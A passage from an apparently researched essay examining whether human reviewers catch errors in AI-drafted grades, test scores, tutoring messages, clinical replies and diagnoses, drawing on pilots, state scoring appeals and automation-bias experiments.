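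In *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2025) followed 19 teachers in Washington state who tried the grading tool of a platform called Colleague AI. Students in 33 classrooms submitted 936 pieces of work. The tool scored some of a marine biology teacher's students out of 20 on an assignment worth 10 points. An engineering teacher found that it took off points for things that weren't in the rubric. One English teacher's students were confused when very positive comments came with a low score.

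The teachers trusted the comments more than the scores, and several treated the comments as a first draft, but their survey answers were less enthusiastic. Of the 13 who replied, 57% found the comments clear and useful, 24% found them vague or unhelpful, and 18% found them incorrect or misleading. That 18% is only two or three people, and all the teachers had volunteered for the pilot.

Teachers could let students read the model's comments straight away and resubmit their work. Students then saw the comments before any teacher had looked at them, although the grade did not count until the teacher returned it. This seems reasonable for practice work, since students can use quick comments while they still remember the task. But on average only 8.7% of students submitted anything twice, partly because some teachers allowed only one submission. There is less reason to show students unchecked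 comments if they don't revise their work.

A science teacher in the pilot asked students whether the AI could grade all their work. They all said no, because they wanted the teacher to see their jokes. The teacher thought the AI's comments were better.

In *I Built an AI Grading Tool*, Swanson (2026), an engineering teacher, describes a tool he built after two days of field trips left him with about 450 ungraded assignments. It could draft a grade and a comment and return both to the student without another click from him. A student told Swanson that an encouraging comment had motivated him to redo an assignment, but Swanson had never seen the comment. He removed the automatic return feature in April 2026 and now looks at every grade and comment before a student does.

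The comment was accurate, and the student learned something from it. Without the tool, Swanson would probably have marked a backlog like this just "credit" or "no credit", with no comments. But it bothered him that the student believed his teacher had written the comment. A label would have solved that problem. The tool has also taken off points a few times for work it missed, usually because a screenshot cut off the edge of the page, and Swanson found out when students complained. He says they are much quicker to challenge the AI's grades than his. If other students are like his, telling them that a model drafted their grade would also help to expose its errors.

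### Does checking the marks save any time?

Jisc, a British body that supports technology in colleges and universities, has been running a year-long pilot of AI marking. According to Jisc's *New findings highlight the benefits of a collaborative approach to AI*, staff and students from 38 institutions took part. One of the pilot's few rules was that a human had to oversee any marking or feedback by AI.

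Getting markers to review AI feedback properly proved harder than the organisers expected. Jisc's *The Practicalities of Keeping the Human in the Loop* (2026) describes two problems. The AI's feedback can sway markers who meant to review it critically, and markers may only glance at the essay and the feedback before clicking "next". Jisc attributes the second problem to the purpose of the tools rather than to laziness. Institutions adopt them to reduce workload, so markers reasonably expect to be able to trust them to some extent, and a marker who has to study both the essay and the feedback may as well write the feedback herself.

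Jisc gathered these findings from discussion sessions, feedback forms and conversations. They show what worried markers, but not how often markers missed an error. A Greek experiment with 1,339 teachers offers better evidence on that.

The pilot's most promising answer is what Jisc calls dual marking. The marker reads the essay and makes notes before seeing the AI's feedback. She then gives the tool her notes on both the essay and the feedback, and it writes a second draft. She concentrates on how well the essay works as a whole, while the AI assesses it against the criteria and writes up the feedback. Rodriguez and other American judges recommend the same human-first order for rulings. It should protect the marker's overall judgment from anchoring, but it gives less protection on the individual criteria, where she may still accept the AI's assessment without checking it.

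Jisc says that dual marking allows both oversight and time savings. Tom Moule, who wrote Jisc's account, was more cautious in Times Higher Education's *Retaining human oversight of AI marking ‘complex’, trial finds* (2026), suggesting that the benefit may be richer and faster feedback for the same effort. Neither statement comes with timings. A marker who reads every essay first can save time only on the writing up, so the saving depends on how much she used to write.

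One of the tools, Graide, doesn't use a language model. It compares a student's work with earlier work by other students and suggests comments the teacher has already written on similar work. The teacher only has to check whether her own comment fits this student, which is easier than checking a new paragraph of praise and criticism.

### Where models and human markers disagree

A marker who skims does less harm if the model's marks are good. OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, the report of a project led from Cambridge, compared marks from Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 with those human examiners had already given psychology students' essays. The University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* (2026) says there were over 750 essays. The table shows the three models' combined marks.

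| University | Same degree class as the human | Average gap in marks | Weighted agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cambridge | 63% | 5.2 | 0.61 |
| Nottingham | 53% | 5.2 | 0.42 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 35% | 8.3 | 0.33 |

A British degree class usually spans ten marks, with a first starting at 70, so a five-mark gap will often move an essay into another class. Weighted agreement is 1 when two markers always agree and 0 when they agree no more than by chance. It weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a gap of two classes counts four times as much as a gap of one.

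Two human examiners often disagree about an essay, so a model shouldn't be expected to agree with them perfectly. At Cambridge, the models' weighted agreement with the examiners was close to the level expected between two humans, according to OpRaise. At the other two universities it was lower. Each university therefore has to test a model on its own essays rather than rely on another university's results.

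The models gave middling marks too readily. On average, every model gave several points less than the human marker to an essay the human marked at 75, and several points more to one marked at 50. Some of this would happen with any second marker, because an essay that gets 75 has often had a slightly generous examiner, and one that gets 50 a slightly harsh one. But the models' marks were also less spread out overall. OpRaise puts the spread at between 0.47 and 0.82, where 1 would match the human markers, and chance differences between examiners can't easily explain that.

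Because the model gives excellent and very weak essays marks closer to the middle, it is hard to decide which essays a person should check. If a university asked staff to check only the essays with very high or very low marks, they would miss many of those that most need a human reader.

The models also gave higher marks to longer essays with a wider vocabulary and more complex sentences, though these features had almost no relation to the marks humans gave. The effects were small, but students could learn to exploit them.

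Checking one model's grade against a second model's doesn't help much. The three models' grades agreed more with one another than with the examiners' grades, and at least two of the models gave the same degree class in over 99% of cases. A marker who tries another model will usually get the same answer and may wrongly take it as confirmation.

A different study found the models too generous, according to Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (2026). The two results need not conflict, because the models in the OpRaise data were also generous to weaker essays. They agreed with humans on average at marks somewhere between the upper 50s and low 60s and were generous below that point, so they would look generous overall on a batch of mostly weak essays.

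OpRaise suggests a use that avoids most of these problems. The examiner and a model mark the essay separately, and a large difference between their marks triggers a review. The model can then flag a mistake without giving the examiner a mark to start from.

### Texas: a scoring engine with a human sample

Machines grade the most work with the least review on state tests, although the systems are generally not language models. Texas began using an automated scoring engine for written answers on its STAAR tests in December 2023. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* explains that the engine measures features such as grammar, spelling, sentence variety and meaning, and uses statistical models to predict the score a human would give. The agency told The Austin Chronicle, for its article *Making the Grade*, that the engine is "not 'AI' such as ChatGPT".

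Two human readers normally score each essay, so the engine has two models, each of which imitates one reader. Each model estimates the probability of every possible score. The engine then works out the probability of each total. For a total of 2, for example, it calculates

*P*(2) = *P*₁(0)*P*₂(2) + *P*₁(1)*P*₂(1) + *P*₁(2)*P*₂(0)

where *P*₁ and *P*₂ are the two models' estimates. The engine awards the total with the highest probability, and it separately estimates how likely a human is to agree.

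In spring 2024 the engine scored 9.69 million reading and writing answers, and the state sent about 28% of them to human scorers. The state chose about 10% of all answers at random, about 16% because the engine had low confidence in its score, and about 2% because the answer looked unusual. The human's score replaced the engine's. The scorers couldn't see the engine's score, so it couldn't influence theirs, which is an advantage over asking people to approve a model's drafts.

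The other seven million or so answers received a score that no person had checked. Fixed rules gave some a zero, for instance when an essay had fewer than nine words or was mostly text copied from the test. Nearly 16% of third-grade essays got a zero under such rules.

The state judges the engine by how closely it matches human scorers, and every question passed in 2024. One criterion allows the engine's average score to differ from the human average by up to 0.15 standard deviations. An engine could therefore mark everyone slightly low and still pass. This would make little difference to most students but would matter to those just below a passing score.

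### What the Texas appeals show

A Texas family or school district that doubts a score can ask for a human to rescore the answer. Menchaca (2026), in *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year*, reports 2,758 requests on reading tests in 2024, 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026. In 2026 the state raised more than 13,300 scores, about one for every five requests.

The rescores don't show that the engine gets a fifth of its scores wrong. Districts choose answers that look underscored, and Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025) explains that a rescore can't lower a score. Two careful humans would also disagree about some of these answers, and only disagreements in the student's favour would change a score. In 2025 a Texas court ruled against districts that had challenged the tests, and said that a changed score shows that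 the engine and a human disagreed, but not which of them was right.

Humans had given 42% of the scores that the state raised on appeal in 2026. If humans first scored about 28% of answers that year, as in 2024, then their scores were more likely than the engine's to go up on appeal. This comparison is slightly unfair to the human scorers, because they get the borderline answers. Still, the appeals are not good evidence that the engine scores worse than humans do.

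The third-grade results are harder to explain away. In 2025 Dallas sent in about 450 third-grade tests for rescoring, and 85% received higher scores, nearly 40% of them by four or more points out of ten. The rubric may be partly responsible, because an essay that scores zero for its ideas automatically scores zero for spelling and grammar too. If the engine gives an essay zero for ideas and a human gives it the lowest passing score, the total can rise from 0 to as much as 6. A single disagreement about a weak essay could therefore look like a very large scoring error, and it has the same effect on the school as one.

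### Who notices a wrong score

An appeals window allows a score to be reviewed after it has taken effect, but only if the student or her school suspects that it is wrong and asks in time. According to the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023), the request has to go through the district within a specific window, and there is a fee, which the state waives if the score changes.

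The fee was $50 in 2025. Ben Jones, the principal of Thomas Jefferson High School in Dallas, where most students come from low-income families, doubted that parents would risk it. The district took the risk instead and submitted 5,420 tests. Scores rose on 35% of them, so it would have owed about $176,000 for the rest. Of the 59 tests from Jones's school, 22 received higher scores, and seven students turned out to have passed English. The new results arrived weeks after the school year ended, when some students already thought they would have to take a remedial class.

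Districts have their own reason to appeal, because the state grades schools from A to F largely on these scores. CBS News' *Dozens of Arlington ISD campuses get improved ratings after appeal to TEA* reports that an appeal over machine-scored writing raised the letter grades of six schools. Appeals help students whose districts have the money and staff to file them, but a student elsewhere may have an equally wrong score and never find out. Allison Matney, who directs the Texas Center for School Accountability, attributes the rise in requests to greater awareness among districts. The number of corrections is therefore a better measure of how many people asked for one than of how many scores were wrong.

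Students whose scores are too high have no reason to appeal, so figures from the appeals process don't include them. Some of these students may miss extra teaching that they need.

Texas has started to rely less on people noticing scoring errors. In December 2025 it began automatically sending essays to human readers for rescoring when the student was within one point of the next performance level, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level* (2026). The same document says that a new law requires rescoring by hand from the 2027–28 school year. A new test will replace STAAR that year, according to the agency's *House Bill 8 Frequently Asked Questions* (2025). The automatic check can still miss a student whose essay scored zero but should have scored six, because the missing points may leave her too far below the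 next level to qualify.

The state also finds and corrects some scoring errors without any request. In 2026 its annual review raised the scores of about 27,200 students, twice as many as the appeals did, according to Texas Public Radio's *After rescoring STAAR exams, 11 Texas districts seeing A-F grades improve* (2026). The affected answers were short typed ones that had not gone through the scoring engine, and the original rules for a correct answer had been too strict. The agency gave the example of a student who types "ferst" for "first". Errors like this are easier to fix in bulk because one decision settles every identical answer.

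### The Massachusetts error

In Massachusetts the error came from a technical fault. The state uses automated scoring for essays on its MCAS tests. The Massachusetts Department of Elementary and Secondary Education (2024) describes a system that learns from thousands of essays that humans scored and passes any essay it can't score to a person. This sounds more like Texas's engine than a chatbot. Officials were discussing the technology by May 2018, well before ChatGPT, according to a memo from the department (2019).

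In July 2025 a teacher at an elementary school in Lowell noticed that some students' scores didn't match their essays. The district's assistant superintendent reread three of the essays. Two scores were off by one and two points, and the AI scoring system had given the third essay a zero, while she gave it six out of seven. According to *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025), the state found that the error had affected about 1,400 of 750,000 essays, and the contractor had them rescored. Officials described this as one or two students in each of 145 districts, but 1,400 essays would average nearly ten per district.

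Humans also score 10% of the essays as a check. If the faulty scores were spread evenly, about 140 of them should have been in that sample, yet it was a teacher who reported the problem. One likely reason is that 140 bad scores are hard to spot among 75,000. Human and machine scores often differ by a point, and a fault that affects one essay in 500 barely changes the average. Checking only the largest gaps between human and machine scores, such as a zero against a six, would have been much more likely to reveal the fault.

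The timing was better in Massachusetts than in Texas because Massachusetts sends preliminary results to districts and gives them time to report problems before families get full reports in the autumn. For most purposes, the teacher's complaint therefore counts as review before the results took effect, and nobody had to pay $50 for it. But she caught the error only because she knew her students' writing well enough to be surprised by the results.

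### Tutoring with a person in between

A tutor has to answer while the student waits, so there is no time for appeals. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a randomised trial by Google and Eedi, a maths-learning platform, with 165 students in British secondary schools. When a student opened a chat for help, the platform randomly assigned the student to a human tutor or to LearnLM, Google's language model for teaching. Seventeen expert tutors read every message LearnLM drafted and could approve, edit or replace it before the student saw it.

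Students who used LearnLM with supervision did at least as well as students with a human tutor on every measure, and were 5.5 percentage points more likely to solve a new kind of problem correctly. But no group in this small trial used LearnLM without supervision, so the trial can't show how much the tutors' checking contributed, or whether it sometimes made a good message worse.

The share of messages that tutors approve with little or no editing is a poor measure of how carefully they check them, as edit counts are in a clinic. A tutor who reads 100 messages closely and finds nothing wrong with 80 could leave the same log as one who rewrites 20 for stilted wording and approves the other 80, including four with algebra mistakes.

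The students would probably not have done so well on new problems if their tutors had approved a lot of bad maths. But a rare error would hardly affect the average, and experts who know they are in a safety trial may read more carefully than a tutor who has been approving messages all year.

When a tutor based on a language model answers students directly, nobody checks its messages before the student reads them. A teacher can at best read the conversation later. The student is poorly placed to catch a mistake, because she asked for help with something she doesn't yet understand. The Eedi result is therefore weak support for buying an unsupervised tutor, even one that runs on the same model.

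## Do reviewers catch the errors put in front of them?

Reviewers miss many errors. In one simulation, doctors let through about two-thirds of the faulty drafts that researchers had mixed in with good ones. In a Greek experiment, teachers who were shown an obviously wrong mark corrected, on average, only about half of the error. Nobody appears to have run a similar test on judges.

Both results come from experiments that planted errors, since approval logs can't show what reviewers miss.

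### Doctors replying to patients

Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply, and asked them to edit the replies before "sending" them. Four of the drafts contained errors. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the doctors came from 13 clinical sites around Baltimore and Washington and missed 66.6% of the faulty drafts on average. Each error was missed by at least 13 of the 20 doctors, and only one doctor addressed all four.

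Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the errors. One draft misspelled the name of a medicine, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third did not address urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth, whose error only five doctors caught, gave general advice about stomach viruses for a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a complication of diabetes that can kill within days.

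Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each faulty draft unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least 20% must have edited each faulty draft but left the error in. A hospital that treats edits as a sign of careful review would have counted those doctors as careful.

Afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the drafts and 75% thought them safe to use, although all but one had just sent a patient something wrong, presumably without knowing it. Doctors who miss an error in real life usually don't find out either, so experience with the tool may raise their trust without making them better at checking its drafts.

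The experiment had only 20 doctors. Fifteen of them missed the error in the ketoacidosis draft, which is compatible with a true miss rate of about 53% to 89%. A different set of four errors might also have given quite different results. The doctors had no real patients to worry about, which may have made them careless, though people who know that researchers will study their work often take more care than usual.

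A more serious weakness is that no group answered the same messages without drafts. The experiment therefore measures how many errors the doctors missed, but not how many of those misses the drafts caused. Some doctors might have overlooked the blood clot even if they had written their own replies.

### Doctors making a diagnosis

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues randomly assigned 44 doctors in Pakistan to two groups of 22 and gave each doctor 75 minutes to diagnose six invented cases. All had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate a model's answers critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) alongside their usual sources. One group saw the recommendations as the model had written them, while the other saw a set in which the researchers had put deliberate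 errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

Three doctors scored the answers without knowing which group each came from. They gave credit for the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps.

| | Unaltered advice | Errors in half the cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
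| Top diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

These averages include the three cases in which both groups saw the same advice, so they understate the effect of a wrong recommendation. If the groups did equally well on those three, the whole raw gap of 14.4 points in top diagnoses came from the other three, and the doctors with faulty advice got only about 62% of those right. NEJM Clinician reports that roughly 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. The rest were unlikely to be misled by it, so the doctors who read the wrong advice probably did worse than 62%.

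Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that the trial shows the effect of wrong information from any source. A doctor who read the same wrong diagnosis in a colleague's referral letter might have made just as many mistakes, in which case "automation bias" would be the wrong name for the problem. They are right that this design can't separate the effect of the AI label from the effect of the wrong advice. Qazi and colleagues would have needed a third group that received the same faulty recommendations under the name of a senior colleague. Any additional mistakes in the group with the AI label would then be due to the label. A group with no advice would also have shown how many of these cases the doctors get wrong unaided.

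The objection matters less to a hospital deciding whether to rely on review, because the patient receives the wrong diagnosis whether the doctor deferred to a machine or simply believed what she read. But it affects the choice of remedy, since a warning about AI won't help much if doctors believe wrong advice from anyone. It also makes the comparison with clerks' drafts less reassuring, because judges have probably been missing clerks' errors too.

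People miss planted errors even without AI advice to distract them. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) mentions an earlier experiment at a large machine-learning conference in which researchers inserted a flaw into a paper and only one of 79 human reviews identified it.

Still, wrong advice seems to lead people into errors they would not have made alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice made an accurate decision much more likely, while wrong advice pushed accuracy significantly below the participants' unaided baseline. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found a milder effect. Less experienced doctors diagnosed rare blood diseases better with a model's suggestions, but biased suggestions took away much of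 the gain.

Experience offers some protection, at least in radiology. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The researchers had made up both the product and its suggestions. They made the first ten suggestions correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

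| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists overcame wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the beginners, but still failed more than half the time. All three groups also disagreed with about a fifth of the correct suggestions, so they weren't just copying the answer. But a radiologist choosing a category for an ambiguous image has less information than a doctor reading about a child's symptoms, so these results may not apply to written drafts.

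GPT-4o and most of the other models in these trials are now out of date. Current models make fewer mistakes and would probably recognise a textbook case of ketoacidosis. That leaves a doctor fewer errors to catch, but it doesn't obviously make her better at catching them. In Qazi's trial, the errors came from the researchers rather than the model.

### Teachers correcting a mark

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, made the comparison missing from Qazi's trial. They showed each of 1,339 Greek teachers one student's exercise in the teacher's own subject area, with five answers and an incorrect mark of 5 out of 10. They told a random half that the mark came from a colleague and the other half that it came from an algorithmic grading system, although no AI had marked the work.

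The researchers also varied the direction of the error without changing the mark. In the harsh version, the student had four answers right and deserved 8. In the lenient version, the student had only one right and deserved 2. A list told the teacher which answers were correct, so she could work out the fair mark by counting. She then gave her own mark, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair one:

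gap = |teacher's mark − fair mark|

A teacher who leaves the 5 unchanged has a gap of 3, and one who fully corrects it has a gap of 0. The last column below uses the average gaps to show what share of the three-point error the teachers removed.

| Version | Label | Average gap | Share of the error removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harsh (fair mark 8) | Colleague | 1.39 | 54% |
| Harsh (fair mark 8) | AI | 1.59 | 47% |
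| Lenient (fair mark 2) | Colleague | 1.94 | 35% |
| Lenient (fair mark 2) | AI | 1.82 | 39% |

In the main result, harsh marks left a 22% larger gap when they carried the AI label. This figure comes from a regression that compares teachers of the same subject in the same county and adjusts for age, experience and other differences. The estimated effect of the label is 0.302 points (95% interval about 0.1 to 0.5), compared with an average gap of 1.386 points with a colleague's mark. The raw averages differ in the same direction, but by only 0.2 points, or about 14%.

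Teachers were randomly assigned to see one label or the other and everything else stayed the same, so the label must have caused the difference. This is evidence that people defer to a machine more than to a colleague, at least when the machine is strict. But the effect is small. The AI label lowered the student's grade by two or three tenths of a point on a ten-point scale, whereas the average teacher who saw a colleague's harsh mark still graded the student nearly a point and a half too low. Zwaan and her co-authors therefore seem to be mostly right in this setting, since the wrong mark affected grades far more than its source did.

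Even that comparison is incomplete, because every teacher saw the suggested mark of 5 before marking the exercise. Some may have disagreed with the rule of two points per correct answer, or been reluctant to give anyone 2 out of 10. Part of the remaining error could therefore come from how they ordinarily mark rather than from the suggested mark.

For lenient marks, Goulas and colleagues found no significant difference between the labels. The interval runs from 0.63 points less error with the AI label to 0.41 points more, so it doesn't rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. A combined analysis, however, found that the label's effect differed between harsh and lenient marks. Under both labels, teachers removed less of the error from lenient marks than from harsh ones.

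Goulas and colleagues are less convincing on why teachers let the harsh AI mark stand. They attribute most of the effect to teachers seeing the AI as more able, yet they also report that teachers rated the AI as less able than the human colleague in both versions. The teachers gave these ratings after choosing their marks, so some may have been justifying those marks. On average, the teachers were slightly unwilling to let AI grade at all, but like Skitka's student pilots, they relied on the system despite their doubts.

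The main limit of the experiment is that the error was so easy to find. It tests whether teachers will overrule a mark they can see is wrong, but a teacher checking an essay has to find the problem first. That takes work, and people do less of it when a machine has already given an answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggested labels for data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion from an AI when correcting it took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably.

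*EduPanel* (2026) comes closer to the work of checking. Education experts reviewed a language model's ratings of teaching videos after the researchers had deliberately altered some of the ratings. The experts caught 44% of the altered ratings and objected to 10% of the correct ones. They caught 29% of the errors of two points, 41% of those of three points and 55% of those of four. The right rating for a lesson is partly a matter of opinion, but the researchers report that detection held up across five ways of defining it.

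The false alarms could outweigh the errors caught. In the earlier formula for residual error, these experts have a *d* of 0.44, and an *f* of 0.10 if every objection to a correct rating spoiled it. Review would then reduce the number of errors only if the model got more than about 19% of ratings wrong. In practice, the experts rarely revised their own ratings after seeing the model's, so noticing a problem did not necessarily lead them to change a rating.

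### What reviewers do remove

The best evidence in favour of review comes from a study of older software. Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents*, followed 217 notes that 144 doctors dictated in 2016 at hospitals in Massachusetts and Colorado. A speech recogniser, not a language model, turned each recording into text, a professional transcriptionist edited the text, and the doctor then reviewed and signed it. The researchers planted no errors. They compared each version with a careful transcript of the recording and counted the errors that could affect a patient's care.

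| Version of the note | Notes with at least one clinically significant error | Total number of such errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From the speech recogniser | 63.6% | 468 |
| After the transcriptionist | 14.7% | 41 |
| After the doctor signed | 7.8% | 21 |

The overall improvement, which O'Kane and colleagues credit to human review, is large, but the transcriptionists made most of it. They removed 91% of the clinically significant errors, and the doctors then removed about half of those that remained. With an AI scribe, the draft usually goes straight to the doctor, so the figure for doctors is more relevant. It is a little unfair to them, though, because the transcriptionists had already removed the easy errors.

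Half is still better than the one-third that Biro's doctors caught. But the doctors who dictated had an advantage, because they were checking their own words rather than a model's opinion about a stranger. Many of the recogniser's mistakes were also hard to overlook, such as turning "follow up in 3 to 5 days" into "neck veins are evaluated" and "Camry" into "academy".

Missing words were harder to spot than nonsense substitutions. After the transcriptionists had finished, 31 nonsense substitutions remained, and the signing doctors reduced them to 12, a cut of 61%. They reduced missing words only from 174 to 133, a cut of 24%. Both counts include errors that didn't matter to the patient. In one case, a doctor had prescribed oxycodone, an opioid, every four hours *as needed* for pain. The recogniser dropped "as needed", the transcriptionist didn't restore it, and the doctor signed an instruction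 to take the drug every four hours.

O'Kane and colleagues report that in simulations of AI scribes, reviewers miss consequential errors even under controlled conditions, and that omissions may be especially hard to spot.

Even people whose only task is to find errors miss some. Zhou and colleagues had two people independently search a subset of the notes, and each missed about 22% of the errors that the other found. Most of the errors that only one of them found were minor, but a busy clinician can't be expected to do better.

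### Judges and clerks

No published trial seems to have planted errors in a language model's draft ruling and counted how many judges or clerks caught them. Mehmood and colleagues instead measured the speed and quality of Pakistani judges' work. The closest study is *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), done with the Los Angeles County court, which bears on how much reviewers rely on wrong advice in cases where the defendant never responded.

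The Georgia orders show that judges sometimes sign rulings containing invented citations, but nobody knows how many such orders other judges caught and sent back. This is a large gap in the evidence because courts rely so much on the judge's review.

Research on sentencing gives some reason to doubt that judges are immune to anchoring. Englich reviewed studies of anchoring in the courtroom, none of which involved AI, and found that the sentence a prosecutor asks for pulls the eventual sentence towards it. It also pulls the sentence the defence lawyer recommends, apparently without the lawyer noticing. Expertise did not reduce the effect.

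However, many errors in a draft ruling are easier to settle than which sentence to choose from a range. For example, a judge can look up whether a cited case exists. Judges may therefore catch false citations if they have time, but they may be less likely to notice when a summary leaves out an inconvenient witness.

The missing trial would not be especially hard to run. Pakistan's judicial academy already sets judges assignments as part of its course. It could give three groups of judges a short case file, and give two of the groups a draft ruling that cites an invented precedent, misquotes a statute and omits a piece of testimony. It could tell one of these two groups that a model wrote the draft and the other that a clerk did. The third group could write the ruling from the file alone.

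### Why rare errors are harder to catch

All these experiments contain far more errors than a clinic would tolerate. Errors appeared in 22% of the drafts in Biro and colleagues' study, 30% of the images after the first ten in the mammogram study, and half of the cases for which Qazi and colleagues altered advice. Every teacher in the Greek study saw a wrong mark. Reviewers may catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare, as Lyell and colleagues warned.

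The clearest evidence that rarity matters comes from tasks in which people search images for a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original experiment, by Wolfe and colleagues. People missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when 1% did. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, later studies found the same effect in trained radiologists and airport security staff, and it has been hard to reduce.

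Part of the explanation is that reviewers are behaving sensibly. Suppose a reviewer has a vague feeling that something in a draft is off. If half of all drafts are wrong, that feeling is enough to make this one probably wrong. If 1% are wrong, the odds before she reads it are 99 to 1 that the draft is fine, and she needs evidence 99 times as strong to conclude that it is probably wrong. She should act on weaker evidence when a missed error could kill someone, but even then she needs stronger evidence as errors become rarer.

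Another part is boredom. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials and tracked how often their minds wandered. They attribute most of the misses to lapses of attention. A reviewer whose mind wanders can likewise miss an error she would otherwise have easily recognised.

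People also put in less effort when they believe the AI is good. In *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins describes an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which recruiters assessed résumés with help from AI systems of different quality. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each résumé and followed its recommendations blindly, while those with the worse AI stayed more alert and got better at working with it.

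Paying reviewers for accuracy doesn't easily solve this. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, two professors at the Wharton School, have analysed the problem mathematically, and Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises their conclusion: the more reliable the AI becomes, the more it costs to keep people vigilant. A simplified version of the argument uses the earlier notation, in which *e* is the model's error rate and *d* the share of errors a reviewer catches when she checks. Let *c* be what the effort of checking one draft is worth to her, *a* the chance that an auditor later examines that draft, and *P* the penalty if the auditor finds an error she approved. Checking is worth her while only if

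*P* > *c* / (*e* × *d* × *a*)

Suppose checking a draft takes a nurse effort worth $1, she catches 60% of errors when she checks, and auditors look at one draft in ten. If the model is wrong 5% of the time, the penalty for an error the auditors find has to exceed about $333 to make checking worthwhile for her. At an error rate of 1% it has to exceed $1,667, and at 0.1% nearly $17,000. Few nurses would accept a job on those terms. A conscientious nurse would check without any penalty, but a clinic that needs every reviewer to be conscientious at all times is relying on something it can't easily measure.

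A better model can make patients safer even if doctors check its work less carefully. The doctors in Biro's study missed two-thirds of the errors. If a new model made a tenth as many errors and the doctors stopped checking altogether, only about 15% as many errors would reach patients as before. Patients would be safer as long as the new model's errors were no more serious and the clinic didn't respond by giving it harder work.

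But less and less of that safety comes from the reviewer. At the detection rates in Wolfe's experiment, people checking 1,000 images would find 465 of 500 targets if half the images contained one, but only seven of ten if 1% did. A clinic that moves to a much better model can still tell patients that a nurse checks every message, but this will be less of an assurance each year. Patients are in danger if the model suddenly gets worse, perhaps because an update introduces a fault or the clinic starts seeing a different group of patients. By then the reviewers have learned from thousands of sound drafts that checking is a waste of time.

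It is uncertain how far results from image searches apply to prose. A person looking for a gun knows what guns look like, whereas a nurse reading a draft doesn't know what kind of error to look for, or whether there is one. That should make her task harder, though she has more time per item. Biro and colleagues suspected that the same thing had happened in their study, where 14 of the 18 drafts were fine and the doctors may have relaxed as a result. Researchers have started to look for ways to counter it. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, for example, reports a trial with 72 doctors.

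Testing reviewers at realistic error rates in a laboratory requires a large number of drafts. At an error rate of 1%, each doctor would have to review 400 drafts to see four errors, and 20 doctors would have to review 8,000 between them. A large hospital already handles that many messages. It could plant an occasional error in the ordinary queue, provided the software holds back any planted draft a clinician approves, so that no patient receives it.

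## Is the result better with a reviewer than from the model alone?

In recent experiments, people usually did better with a language model's help than without it. They rarely did much better than the model alone, and sometimes did worse. A hospital or court that finds its staff do better with a model can easily assume, without evidence, that they also do better than the model alone.

Suppose a nurse answers 80 of 100 patients' questions correctly, a model answers 90 correctly, and the nurse gets 86 right when she works from the model's drafts. The clinic can truthfully say that AI has made its nurse more accurate, but it would get four more answers right by sending the drafts without her review. If the nurse got 90 right alone and the model 80, a joint score of 86 would beat the model, but the clinic would get four more answers right by having the nurse work without it.

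Comparing the joint result with that of the person alone shows whether the model is worth buying, and comparing it with that of the model alone shows whether the reviewer adds accuracy. Only a comparison with the better of the two shows whether they should work together at all, and this is the test of what Gaube and colleagues call synergy.

### Default judgments in Los Angeles

A default judgment is a ruling for the plaintiff when the defendant never responds to the lawsuit. In Los Angeles County, defendants respond in only 6% of debt collection cases, so there is usually no opposing lawyer to find mistakes. According to *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, court staff receive as many as 30,000 requests for default judgments a year. They spend about four minutes on each and have to check more than a dozen legal requirements in that time. The files average about 55 pages,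 which leaves a little over four seconds a page.

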